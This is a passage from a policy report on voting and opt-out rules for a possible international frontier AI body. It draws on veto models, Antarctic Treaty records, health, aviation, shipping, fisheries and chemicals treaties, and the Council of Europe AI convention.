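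Finally, members have to use the middle option. The model has a second equilibrium in which they ignore it and behave exactly as under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues consider this unlikely, and their experiments give them some support. *Unanimous rules in the laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2017) found that groups decided better under majority rule with a veto than under unanimity, and that the strategic model predicted people's votes fairly well. In some cases, though, people seemed to mix strategic voting with sincere voting, in which they follow their own information. How the experimenters presented the rule also made a difference, which suggests that the name and description of the middle option matter. The participants had no government to answer to, so the experiments are better evidence that voters can use the option than that diplomats would use it honestly.

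Bouton and colleagues take their real-world evidence from the Security Council, whose nine-vote minimum and separate veto match their rule. Of the 1,068 resolutions it adopted between 1946 and 1997, 300 lacked the support of at least one permanent member. In December 1973 the Council adopted a resolution that no permanent member had voted for. Abstention clearly allowed the Council to decide more often, but it is harder to tell whether its decisions were better. Some permanent members abstained for diplomatic reasons unrelated to information.

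### Support, silence or veto

Van Elteren and Kleshnina, mathematicians at Queensland University of Technology, start from such diplomatic reasons. In their model, each member knows whether it likes a proposal and can support it, stand aside or veto it. Each member compares supporting and vetoing with standing aside.

Let *h* measure how much the member favours the proposal, with a negative *h* for opposition. Taking a public position either way has a cost, Δ. Supporting the proposal is therefore worth *h* − Δ more than standing aside. A veto is worth

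*G* = −*h* − Δ − *c* − *b*

where *c* is the extra cost of blocking, and *b* is what the member gains whenever the group manages to decide something. A veto may also damage later cooperation. The member subtracts βL for this, where L is the future loss and β is the weight it puts on the future. It vetoes only if *G* is greater than βL.

The table uses van Elteren and Kleshnina's illustrative values for the model: Δ = 0.5, *c* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.5. All payoffs are relative to standing aside, which is set to zero.

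| Attitude (*h*) | Value of support | Value of a veto today (*G*) | What the member does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | −2.25 | Supports the proposal |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | −1.55 | Stands aside: it is in favour, but saying so costs too much |
| −1 | −1.5 | −0.25 | Stands aside: it is against, but blocking would leave it worse off today |
| −2 | −2.5 | 0.75 | Stands aside if a veto would cost it at least 0.75 in future cooperation, and otherwise vetoes |

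Members with three different attitudes thus all stay silent. A proposer can also weaken its text until an opponent lets it through, which van Elteren and Kleshnina call accommodation. In this model, a proposal can pass without any member's active support, so a reader who knows only that the text passed cannot tell how many members, if any, wanted it.

Better records would narrow the estimate of how often members stand aside. Suppose a body has adopted 100 decisions, and its minutes show that at least one member stood aside on 10 and that every member voiced support on 30. Members may or may not have stood aside on the other 60, so the share of decisions on which somebody did is between 10% and 70%. If the minutes record only that the decisions passed, the share could be anything from 0% to 100%.

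### The least willing member

The strength of a text depends on how much it demands, which van Elteren and Kleshnina call its bite, *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. An opposed member loses *g* × *x* if the text passes. The most that member *i* will let through is

*x̄ᵢ* = (*bᵢ* + *cᵢ* + βLᵢ) / *gᵢ*

and the most that the whole group can adopt is the lowest of these limits:

*x\** = min{1, *x̄₁*, *x̄₂*, … , *x̄ₙ*}

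For example, let a bite of 1 stand for compulsory testing of every frontier model before release, and 0.3 for sharing the results of tests that companies choose to run. Estmark gains 0.2 from any group decision and would lose 2 from compulsory testing. Blocking would lose it 0.2 and put another 0.2 of future cooperation at risk. Its limit is therefore 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. If Delvia's limit is 0.7 and the other three states would accept anything, the group can adopt a rule with a bite of 0.3. The result would be the same if the other four states all had limits of 0.31, because the number of opponents makes no difference.

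The supporters can raise the limit by giving Estmark more to lose. If a veto put 0.8 of future cooperation at risk instead of 0.2, Estmark's limit would rise to 0.6. A state that leads in AI and needs little from the others has a small L. Steinberg's account of world trade talks, in which the largest members had the least to lose by refusing a deal, fits this well.

### How flexible drafting weakens a threat

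Accommodation makes agreement easier, but it can make the members' threats less believable. In a simplified version of the model, two members take turns proposing texts. A text with bite *x* gives *x* to the member proposing it and takes *x* from the other, and a veto carries a penalty of 0.5.

If the responding member ignores the future, it accepts a bite of up to 0.5. Now suppose both members understand that after any veto they will pass only empty texts for ever. Accepting a demanding text becomes more attractive, because the responder will get to propose one itself next time. If it values next year's benefits at 0.8 of this year's, its total loss from taking turns with texts of bite *x* is *x* / 1.8. It accepts as long as this is no more than 0.5, so the two can pass texts with a bite of up to 0.9.

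The threat works only if the members would carry it out. After a veto, the next proposer is supposed to offer an empty text and get nothing. But it could offer a text with a bite of, say, 0.4, which the responder would rather accept than lose 0.5 by blocking it. Because the proposer gains by ending the punishment early, and the responder can see this in advance, the understanding fails. The two can still agree, but only on texts with a bite of up to 0.5.

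Van Elteren and Kleshnina find that the threat of ending without a real agreement survives if members may choose only between the agreed text and an empty one. Requiring the text to have a minimum strength, or penalizing departures from the agreed proposal, can also preserve that threat. A body with such rules could pass more demanding texts, but it would pass nothing of substance if one member refused. At the Geneva weapons conference, delegates could rewrite the mandate until half past three in the morning. Russia had little reason to fear that its objections would end in no mandate, because each one brought a milder draft.

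Van Elteren and Kleshnina also let simulated members learn by trial and error. In one setting, where the relationship was very likely to continue, pairs agreed in 95% of the final rounds after two million rounds of practice. But only 0.3% of pairs had learned rules that neither member could gain by breaking in any situation. Most of the weaknesses were in how members would behave after a dispute, which they had rarely experienced. With more optimistic starting expectations, the share of pairs with such rules rose to 38–39% and agreement fell to 77%. These results depend heavily on the set-up, which the researchers did not calibrate to any real institution, but they are a reason not to treat a long run of agreement as proof that a body could survive a serious dispute.

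### What happens to new proposals in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty meetings are a good place to look for these patterns because any consultative party (a state with decision-making rights) can block a substantive decision. States submitted 1,595 working papers to the meetings between 1991 and 2025. Van Elteren and Kleshnina compared the 366 that had a clear enough outcome and proposed either revising an existing arrangement or creating a new one.

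Of the 276 revisions, 80% were adopted at their first meeting, compared with 38% of the 90 new proposals. Part of this 42-point gap arises because the two groups differ in subject, period and committee. After adjusting for these differences, the gap is 28 points, with a 95% interval from 17 to 41.

The meetings recorded a failure to agree on only 7% of new proposals and 2% of revisions. They postponed or referred elsewhere 30% of new proposals, and agreed on another 24% without adopting a formal text. Many of the delayed proposals passed later. Among proposals that sought a formal text and had enough follow-up, 97% of revisions and 83% of new proposals succeeded within two meetings. The gap between these rates was 10 percentage points after adjustment, but with stricter matching of papers to later texts, the data were also compatible with no gap.

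The dispute over emperor penguins shows the difference within a single subject. In 2022 all but one member of the Antarctic Treaty's environmental committee supported special protection for the species, but without consensus the committee could not recommend it. In 2025 the treaty meeting adopted a revised plan for one colony, at Amanda Bay, which China had co-proposed. China continued to oppose special protection for the whole species, and in 2026 it still called that step premature, with Russia's support.

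Weakening a proposal does not always win over its opponents. Supporters of a protected area in the Ross Sea revised their plan repeatedly after 2012 to address Chinese and Russian concerns, and the commission that manages fishing in the Southern Ocean adopted it in 2016. Supporters of a similar plan for East Antarctica cut it from seven areas to three by 2015, but the commission still had not adopted it in 2025.

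The data cannot show that consensus causes the gap between revisions and new proposals. States can revise only what they have already agreed on, so revisions concern subjects where agreement was possible. Many revisions follow a fixed timetable of reviews, and new proposals may be more demanding. Majority-voting bodies may well have a similar gap, but the study includes none for comparison. Van Elteren and Kleshnina also noticed the patterns before they measured them, sorted the papers largely by the wording of their titles and relied partly on AI models to read the reports.

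The reports also don't usually give a state's reasons for letting a text through, so the study cannot show how much of the Antarctic consensus is reluctant. Some measures have stalled after adoption, which may be a sign of reluctance. The meetings adopted binding rules on tourism insurance in 2004, liability for environmental damage in 2005 and landings by cruise passengers in 2009, all by consensus, and none has entered into force.

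### Doubt, opposition and speed

Both groups of researchers accept that members will keep a veto and conclude that members learn very little from one another's silence under consensus. They disagree about what the silent members would have said. Bouton and colleagues assume that most members want the same thing but hold different pieces of evidence, whereas Van Elteren and Kleshnina assume that members want different things and consider what they would lose by objecting.

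A frontier AI body would probably face both situations. Whether a particular model is dangerous is largely a question of evidence, some of it secret, and the body may have only days to decide. A three-way vote with a minimum number of yes votes should help most in these cases. The same rule could backfire when the body decides whether all companies must submit to testing, which is mainly a question of interests. If a state like Delvia abstained because it dislikes the cost, and had no view on safety, its abstention would count against the proposal just as if it had run a test and got a bad result. Asking members to publish a reason with each abstention would help to separate the two, though a government that is hiding its opposition can also hide its reasons.

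Requiring a minimum number of yes votes can also slow a body down. Lukewarm states can abstain under consensus and the text still passes, but with a minimum their abstentions may block it. That risk is worth accepting when members' doubts matter to the decision, but hard to justify for a routine text that most members would tolerate.

The Antarctic record tentatively suggests that when members must adopt rules quickly, a body might do better to start with a modest rule on testing and strengthen it by revision, since a failed revision leaves the existing rule in place. Antarctic meetings take place every year, so a proposal that succeeds at the second attempt arrives a year late, which is a long time in frontier AI. Starting modestly would lose its advantage if the rule had an expiry date, because a single opponent could end the rule by blocking its renewal. Fixed review dates, like those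 for many Antarctic management plans, would keep the rule current without that risk.

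## How can a member opt out of a rule that binds the others?

A member can opt out if the body's treaty lets it reject a rule within a fixed period after its adoption. If the member does nothing, the rule binds it, even if its government never formed a view of the text. A state with this right can reject a rule months later, however it voted and even if it missed the meeting, whereas an OECD member must abstain when the Council decides to avoid being bound.

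Marciniak (2022), in *Procedura milczącej zgody (tacit acceptance)*, traces the method to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, which lawyers regard as the first multilateral treaty to use it. Treaties on health, shipping, fisheries and chemicals have since adopted versions of it. They differ mainly in what a state must do to opt out of a rule.

### Health: ten months to refuse

The International Health Regulations set out how their 196 parties should detect, report and respond to outbreaks that could cross borders. Under the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), such regulations come into force for every member that does not reject them, or enter a reservation to part of them, within a stated period. Parliaments do not have to ratify them unless national law requires it.

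The WHO's member states adopted amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024 that, among other things, created a new top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The WHO's director-general notified governments on 19 September 2024, which gave them until 19 July 2025 to reject the changes. The British government said in a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament that it had used the ten months for a domestic review and accepted all the amendments.

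Until recently, governments had eighteen months to reject amendments to the WHO's International Health Regulations. WHO members shortened this period in 2022, but Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the change, so the old deadline still applied to them. An opt-out can therefore change the procedure for later opt-outs, and the secretariat has to track which version applies to each state.

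The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. In a press release, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the US health department (HHS) said the amendments would let the WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. Experts told FactCheck.org that this was "entirely untrue" (*RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations*, 2025). The mistake had no legal effect, because a government can reject an amendment without giving a reason.

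The press release also noted that the amendments would have bound the United States even though it was leaving the WHO. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to HHS's *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health* (2026). A government that relied on its withdrawal and missed the deadline would have been bound by the amendments.

9Colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) reports that Italy's health minister sent a rejection on the same day as the United States. Policy Circle, an Indian policy website, counts eleven rejections among the 196 parties. The other 185 accepted the amendments or let the deadline pass. A state that rejects an amendment remains bound by the earlier version, so the eleven must still report outbreaks.

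Partial opt-outs face more scrutiny than complete ones. If a state enters a reservation and at least a third of the other parties object to it, the matter can go to the World Health Assembly, where a majority can refuse the reservation as incompatible with the purpose of the regulations. The assembly has no such power over a complete rejection. The procedure stops a state from accepting only the convenient parts of a rule while claiming to follow it, but it also gives a government that objects to one provision some reason to reject the regulations entirely.

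### Civil aviation: telling the others what differs

The Chicago Convention set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose council of elected states adopts technical standards by a two-thirds majority. A standard takes effect unless a majority of ICAO's member states disapprove. A single state cannot stop a standard but can file a "difference".

Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard, or thinks it needs a different rule, must notify ICAO at once. When ICAO amends an existing standard, a state that does not intend to change its own regulations has 60 days to say so. ICAO then informs the other states. A government can file a difference on a single sentence of a standard and follow the rest.

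A state that opts out this way does not need permission or have to justify its decision. But other members do not have to recognise its aircraft and crew certificates if they fall below the minimum international standards. An aircraft or pilot with such a certificate needs permission from each country on the route. The United States and the European Union also restrict airlines from countries whose safety oversight they consider inadequate. A government can therefore keep its own rule at home, but its airlines may lose access to foreign airports.

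Members cannot opt out of ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas. The convention applies those rules to everyone there, because two aircraft in the same airspace cannot safely follow different rules on which of them gives way.

The weak point is notification, because some states neither comply with a standard nor report the difference, and ICAO has to find the gaps through audits. An AI body that copied this design would need audits even more, because outsiders cannot see unreleased models. If Estmark, the reluctant developer state in the invented example, filed a difference from the common test, buyers in Arland and Belmar would at least know that its models had not passed, but they would learn nothing if Estmark did not report it.

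### Shipping: silence as acceptance

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, adopted tacit acceptance after its earlier method failed. According to IMO's *Conventions*, amendments to early treaties took effect only after a share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had accepted them. Governments amended the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but too few parties accepted any of those amendments for them to take effect. In 1974 governments had to write a new convention that included all the amendments.

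The *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships*, known as MARPOL, uses the newer method for its technical annexes. *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973) sets out the steps in Article 16:

1. A committee of the parties adopts the amendment by two-thirds of those present and voting.
2. The committee sets a period of at least ten months. The amendment counts as accepted at the end of it unless a third of the parties object, or parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
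3. Six months later the amendment enters into force for all parties except those that have declared, before that date, that they do not accept it or that it needs their express approval.

Under the last exception, a government can refuse the amendment by rejecting it or by saying that it has not decided yet. The second option suits a country whose parliament has yet to vote.

Suppose a convention has 100 parties, of which 40 want an amendment, 10 oppose it, and 50 have no strong view and never file a response. The committee adopts the amendment by 40 votes to 10. Under tacit acceptance, the 10 objections fall short of the third needed to block it, so the amendment enters into force and binds the 90 states that did not object. If the treaty instead required two-thirds of the parties to accept expressly, only 40 would do so, and the amendment would bind nobody even though every state held the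 same opinion as before.

The IMO says amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. Most meet no resistance. For example, *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V*, which made a small change to MARPOL's rules on rubbish from ships, took effect on 1 August 2005 because no government had objected.

Under MARPOL, a party that refuses an amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment alone. But MARPOL requires parties to treat the ships of non-parties no more favourably than their own. A tanker registered in a state that opted out must therefore still meet the new standard when it enters the port of a state that accepted the amendment. The opt-out protects only ships that avoid such ports, which few large merchant ships can do.

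### The dispute over the Net-Zero Framework

In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved a draft amendment to MARPOL, the Net-Zero Framework, which would set a declining limit on greenhouse gas emissions from marine fuel and charge ships that exceeded it. Sixty-three states supported it, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). The United States did not attend. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, notes in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that many states with strong earlier views on the question abstained.

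The committee met again in October 2025 to adopt the text, and this time the opponents also objected to the method of acceptance. Article 16 lets the committee choose express acceptance for a particular amendment, which means two-thirds of the parties, with at least half the world's tonnage, must accept it. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports that the United States, Saudi Arabia and others asked for express acceptance at a late stage. The framework's supporters replied that the IMO had used tacit acceptance for over 50 years.

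The request for express acceptance might have mattered as much as the content of the amendment. BIMCO explains that the draft contained fixed dates because it assumed the amendment would enter into force about 16 months after adoption. With express acceptance, nobody could have said when the amendment would apply, or whether the dates for some duties would already have passed by then.

Express acceptance would also have given more weight to the countries with large shipping registers. cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026) quotes an observer from a German conservation group who counted Panama and Liberia among the opponents in 2026. Ships under their flags make up roughly a third of world tonnage. To block the amendment under tacit acceptance, they would need countries with a further sixth of the tonnage to object as well. Under express acceptance,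 they could block it if countries with slightly more than a sixth did nothing.

The committee never voted on the question. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025). The framework's supporters were probably far short of the two-thirds needed for adoption anyway, although some governments may have voted for the delay without opposing the text. American pressure played a part. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that the United States had threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed a global fee.

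In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to abandon the framework. It called tacit acceptance "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue" in a paper quoted in Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission* (2026). The argument has some merit, because governments agreed to tacit acceptance for technical annexes, and BIMCO concedes that a fund financed by payments from ships is unlike the usual contents of MARPOL. The IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could use the convention for this purpose if they chose. But the United States objected to the charge itself, so it would presumably have opposed the framework even if explicit acceptance had been required.

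The United States could have let the others adopt the framework and then opted out. One likely reason it did not is that the rule on equal treatment in port would have subjected American ships to the charge wherever they called at a participating country. American exporters would also have paid indirectly through higher freight rates on foreign ships. Like Estmark when it fears losing customers abroad, the United States probably had more to gain from blocking the framework than from an exemption.

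Datamar News' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain* (2026) reports that 55 countries spoke for the framework and 51 wanted to reopen or weaken it at the committee's next meeting, which ended on 1 May 2026. The committee cancelled the resumed session planned for 4 December 2026, and governments instead approved an outline for a new text. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the original two emissions limits with one that would later split into two, but it gives neither the new targets nor the date of the split. It would also let companies invest in cleaner shipping projects instead of paying into a fund.

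Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, defended not holding a vote, arguing that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Talks on the new text will resume in April 2027, with another key meeting in October (MarineLink, 2026, *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*). The rules could enter into force in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would first have to comply in 2030.

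Governments never got as far as using tacit acceptance in this case, so it has not failed. It solves the problem of states that do not bother to ratify, but does not help when determined opponents can prevent a two-thirds majority.

### Fisheries: from free objection to a review panel

Fisheries organisations divide a limited catch among their members, so a member that exceeds its share leaves less for the others. Many older organisations nevertheless let members opt out of a catch limit by objecting to it, without conditions. In a notorious case, the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization set a 1995 limit of 27,000 tonnes for Greenland halibut and gave the European Union about 3,400 tonnes of it. The EU objected within the permitted period and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes, more than five times its share. In March 1995 Canadian officers boarded and seized a Spanish trawler, the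 *Estai*, in international waters.

The EU had used a right under the convention. Canada no longer had a legal way to hold the EU to the limit when it responded, and its response had a much weaker legal basis than the EU's action.

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling. Norway objected before the deadline and still hunts whales commercially. Its objection has no expiry date.

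The convention for the South Pacific, which states adopted in 2009 and which covers fish such as jack mackerel on the high seas, makes objecting much harder. Its commission tries for consensus but can decide matters of substance by a three-quarters majority. A member then has 60 days to object, and Article 17 attaches three conditions:

- The objection must rest on one of two grounds: the decision unjustifiably discriminates against the member, or it conflicts with the convention or other relevant international law.
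- The member must adopt alternative measures that are equivalent in effect to the decision and that start on the same date.
- A review panel of three experts examines the objection and the alternative within weeks.

If the panel finds neither discrimination nor a conflict with the law, the member must carry out the decision or take the matter to formal dispute settlement.

Russia objected in 2013, after the commission divided the jack mackerel catch according to past catches and gave Russia no share. Russia then set its own quota. The panel agreed that the decision discriminated against Russia but found that Russia's quota was not equivalent, because it added to the total catch. It recommended another arrangement that kept the total within the limit. In 2018 Ecuador objected to its share, and the panel found no unjustified discrimination.

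Both governments got a hearing, but neither could set its own quota the way the EU did in 1995. The Northwest Atlantic organisation has since changed its convention in a similar way.

A frontier AI body could use the same conditions. Estmark might object that the common test favours Arland's companies, and would then have to run its own test that was equally good at detecting dangerous capabilities. Equivalence would be hard to judge. Fisheries experts can compare catches in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit for comparing safety tests, so a panel could only compare two tests by trying both on the same models. Estmark would then have to give the panel access to the models it was trying to protect. The permitted grounds for objection would also need care, because a state that objects for national security reasons has no discrimination claim and would either invent one or refuse to join.

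### Chemicals: choosing the default in advance

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 bans or restricts persistent organic pollutants, chemicals such as DDT that stay in the environment for years and build up in animals and people. Its parties add new chemicals to its lists by consensus if possible and otherwise by a three-quarters majority. A new listing binds every party that does not send a notice of non-acceptance within a year.

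The convention also lets a state declare, on joining, that new listings will bind it only when it ratifies them. This permanently reverses the default for that state, so it opts in to each new chemical. Roughly one in ten parties have made the declaration, including Australia, China and India.

This slows adoption considerably. The parties listed several new chemicals in 2009, and India's government approved the ratification of some of them only in October 2020. During those eleven years India remained a full party with a seat at the meetings, and it broke no rule. The delay does not prove that India opposed the bans, because a government with other priorities has little reason to hurry when waiting has no consequences.

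The declaration probably brought in some states that would otherwise have stayed out. It also lets the most cautious members choose their own terms. If a frontier AI treaty offered the same choice, developer states would be the most likely to use it, because each new rule would burden them the most.

### Ozone: adjustments without an opt-out

Parties to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, cannot opt out of an "adjustment", a decision to bring forward or deepen the cuts to a chemical the protocol already controls. The parties must first try for consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it.

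A government that cannot accept an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol has to leave the protocol, which requires a year's notice. The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus so far, including one in 2007 that brought forward the end of a class of refrigerants by about ten years. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged hesitant governments to agree, but nobody can separate its influence from that of the protocol's fund for developing countries or the arrival of affordable substitutes.

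This power covers only chemicals that states have already agreed to control. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it, as in 2016 when the parties added a group of powerful greenhouse gases. A state consents once to regulating a substance and then gives up its veto over how fast the others can tighten the rule. In frontier AI, states might agree by treaty to test models for help with biological weapons and let a qualified majority update the pass mark. A test for a different danger would need new consent. The distinction could be hard to maintain, since raising a pass mark far enough might amount to a ban.

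### How much the default matters

In *Treaty Options* (2013), the law professor Jean Galbraith compared treaties that let states opt in to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice with treaties that let them opt out of it. States accepted the court's jurisdiction far more often when acceptance was the default, although a government that studied every rule and weighed its interests would make the same decision either way.

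The UN Convention against Torture has both an opt-out and an opt-in rule, which allows a comparison within one treaty. Its monitoring committee can investigate reports of systematic torture in any state that did not opt out on joining, but it can hear complaints from individuals only against states that have opted in. Fewer than 20 of the roughly 175 parties have opted out of investigations, so around 90% accept them. About 70 parties, or 40%, have accepted individual complaints.

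Part of that gap may reflect differences between the options, because individual complaints can bring many more cases than investigations do. Negotiators also tend to choose an opt-in when they know that many states dislike a provision. Those states would have accepted it less often under any default, which affects comparisons between treaties. The IMO's experience is more persuasive because the subject stayed the same while the procedure changed. None of the amendments of 1966 to 1973 took effect through express acceptance, and most later ones entered into force on schedule.

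The effect could arise because ratification takes officials' time and often a place in a crowded parliamentary calendar, while opting out draws attention and a government may not want to explain to its allies why it refused a rule on safety. Neither obstacle matters much to a government that feels strongly. The United States rejected the health amendments with a press release and a formal notice. Defaults should therefore determine what indifferent states do, such as Delvia in the invented example, and have little influence on a developer state with large companies to protect.

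Rules that bind every member that doesn't object by a deadline could still be useful in frontier AI. Chip production, data centres and skilled researchers are spreading, so a state with no frontier companies when a treaty is signed may acquire some later. If its silence had already bound it, it would have to act deliberately and visibly to release those companies, provided the treaty still allowed that after the deadline.

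### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and countries outside Europe can join. Negotiators finished the text in March 2024, and it opened for signature that September.

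Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructs the talks from interviews with participants. Only the 46 members had votes, so the United States took part as an observer, yet it and the European Commission dominated the negotiations. Many governments wanted a treaty that would attract countries beyond Europe, so a state without a vote had leverage because it could decline to sign.

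The sharpest dispute concerned private companies. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover them by default and to let a party exempt itself. The United States said from the start that it could accept binding rules only for governments' use of AI and for companies acting on a government's behalf. It wanted other companies left out unless a party chose to include them. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the US position. Congress had passed no law that would have let the Biden administration regulate companies more widely, so the administration objected partly because it could not have carried out broader obligations.

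Hoxtell concludes that the American model prevailed. However, the Commission won a requirement that each party state its choice when it ratifies. Under Article 3, a party must address the risks from private companies in keeping with the treaty's purpose, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Because a state cannot ratify without choosing, neither option is formally the default or benefits from inertia. Still, "other appropriate measures" gives a reluctant government wide discretion.

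The United States and the EU swapped sides on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU member states had just insisted on excluding national security from the EU's own AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The United States gave way. A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these respect international law, and it can rely on this exemption without notifying anyone.

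As a result, how the treaty applies to a frontier model depends on who uses or releases it. If a ministry uses the model to decide on benefits, the treaty applies. If a company releases the same model to the public, the treaty's detailed obligations apply only where the party has chosen to extend them to companies. If an intelligence service uses the model, the government can choose not to apply the treaty, without telling the other parties.

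Civil society groups argued that most of the risk to human rights comes from the private sector, and that leaving companies out would make the treaty largely symbolic. European negotiators accepted this omission in return for a wider membership, but they had less to lose than the criticism suggests because the AI Act already binds companies in the EU. Companies seem to have concluded that the treaty would have little effect on them, since their attendance at the plenary meetings fell considerably after a full draft appeared in July 2023.

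It is less clear whether the concession brought in the countries it was meant for. By September 2025 the EU and 16 states had signed the convention, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Ukraine and Uruguay. China had not taken part in the negotiations. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members. Hoxtell's chronology, which runs to the end of 2025, lists none, although the Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU ratify. The Trump administration has since rescinded the executive order behind the American negotiating position and opposes global rules on AI. American ratification therefore looks unlikely, and without it the other parties will have weakened the text for a state that never became a party.

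### What each design asks of a state

The designs place very different demands on a government that wants to be free of a rule.

| Design | If the state does nothing | What it must do to be exempt | What it still owes or risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International Health Regulations | Bound | Reject the amendment within ten months, without giving reasons | The earlier version still applies |
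| Civil aviation standards | Bound | Notify ICAO of the difference, within 60 days if the standard is an amended one | Other states may refuse its certificates, and it cannot differ over the high seas |
| Shipping, with tacit acceptance | Bound, unless a third of the parties or half the tonnage objects | Declare that it does not accept the amendment, or that its express approval is necessary | Its ships must comply in the ports of states that accepted |
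| Older fisheries bodies | Bound | Object before the deadline | Almost nothing: it can set its own quota |
| South Pacific fisheries | Bound | Object within 60 days on one of two grounds and adopt equivalent measures | A panel reviews both the objection and the measures |
| Stockholm Convention, ordinary rule | Bound after a year | Send a notice of non-acceptance within the year | Earlier listings still apply |
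| Stockholm Convention, with a declaration | Not bound | Make the declaration once, on joining | Nothing on a new chemical until it ratifies the listing |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Bound | Leave the protocol, with a year's notice | Everything, until the withdrawal takes effect |
| AI convention, private companies | Cannot ratify without choosing | Declare that it will take "other appropriate measures" | Must still address the risks in its own way |
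| AI convention, national security | Exempt | Nothing | Existing international law |

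## When does one state's opt-out defeat the purpose of an AI rule?

An opt-out defeats the purpose of a rule if everyone's protection depends on the least careful state, or if other members stop complying because one has opted out. It does little harm where one state's contribution is enough to protect everyone. Opt-outs in health, shipping and fisheries are open to every member on the same terms, but losing some members damages a rule far more than losing others.

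### How efforts combine

Economists call a benefit a public good if nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's use leaves no less for others. The economist Scott Barrett, in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), sorts the public goods that countries share by how the countries' efforts combine to produce them. Let *q*₁ to *q*ₙ be the efforts of *n* states, and *G* the level of the benefit they all receive.

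With a summation good, every effort counts equally, wherever it happens:

*G* = *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ

Cuts in greenhouse gases work this way. With a weakest-link good, the state that does least sets the level for everyone:

*G* = min{*q*₁, *q*₂, … , *q*ₙ}

Barrett's clearest example is the eradication of a disease, which fails if the disease survives in a single country. With a best-shot good, only the largest effort counts:

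*G* = max{*q*₁, *q*₂, … , *q*ₙ}

American researchers developed two polio vaccines mainly to protect Americans, and countries around the world now use them.

Suppose the five invented states make efforts of 8 (Arland), 6 (Estmark), 3 (Belmar), 2 (Corvia) and 1 (Delvia), and a state that opts out makes none.

| Who opts out | Sum of efforts | Weakest link | Best shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 20 | 1 | 8 |
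| Delvia | 19 | 0 | 8 |
| Estmark | 14 | 0 | 8 |
| Arland | 12 | 0 | 6 |

If states' efforts add up, the others lose 5% of the benefit if Delvia leaves and 30% if Estmark leaves. A review of Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?* makes the same point about climate change, where Monaco and Montenegro emit too little for their absence to matter. With a weakest-link good, small Delvia can do as much damage as Arland. With a best-shot good, the others keep three-quarters of the benefit even if Arland leaves.

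A weakest-link good is not always hard to supply. Eradicating smallpox cost about $100 million over roughly ten years, beyond what countries were already spending to control the disease, and it has saved about $1.35 billion a year. Once every other country was free of smallpox, the last one had a strong reason to eliminate it too, because success would end the need for vaccination. Other countries helped the poor ones that lacked the means. Estmark, by contrast, can afford to test its models and expects to gain by not doing so.

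### Where the AI tasks fit

A shared science report is close to a best-shot good, because one good report serves every government, including those that contributed no money or experts. The main exception is evidence that only one state can supply. If a developer state keeps its companies' test results secret, the report is less useful to every reader.

Whether one state's opt-out defeats a rule requiring alerts about AI incidents depends on where the incident happens. If a cyberattack is visible from several countries, any one of their governments can warn the rest. If a company loses control of a model on its own servers, its government may be the only one able to warn others. Barrett describes how Chinese authorities concealed the outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS, so other countries could not protect themselves, and it spread around the world within weeks. China had no duty to report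 it, because the international health rules then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

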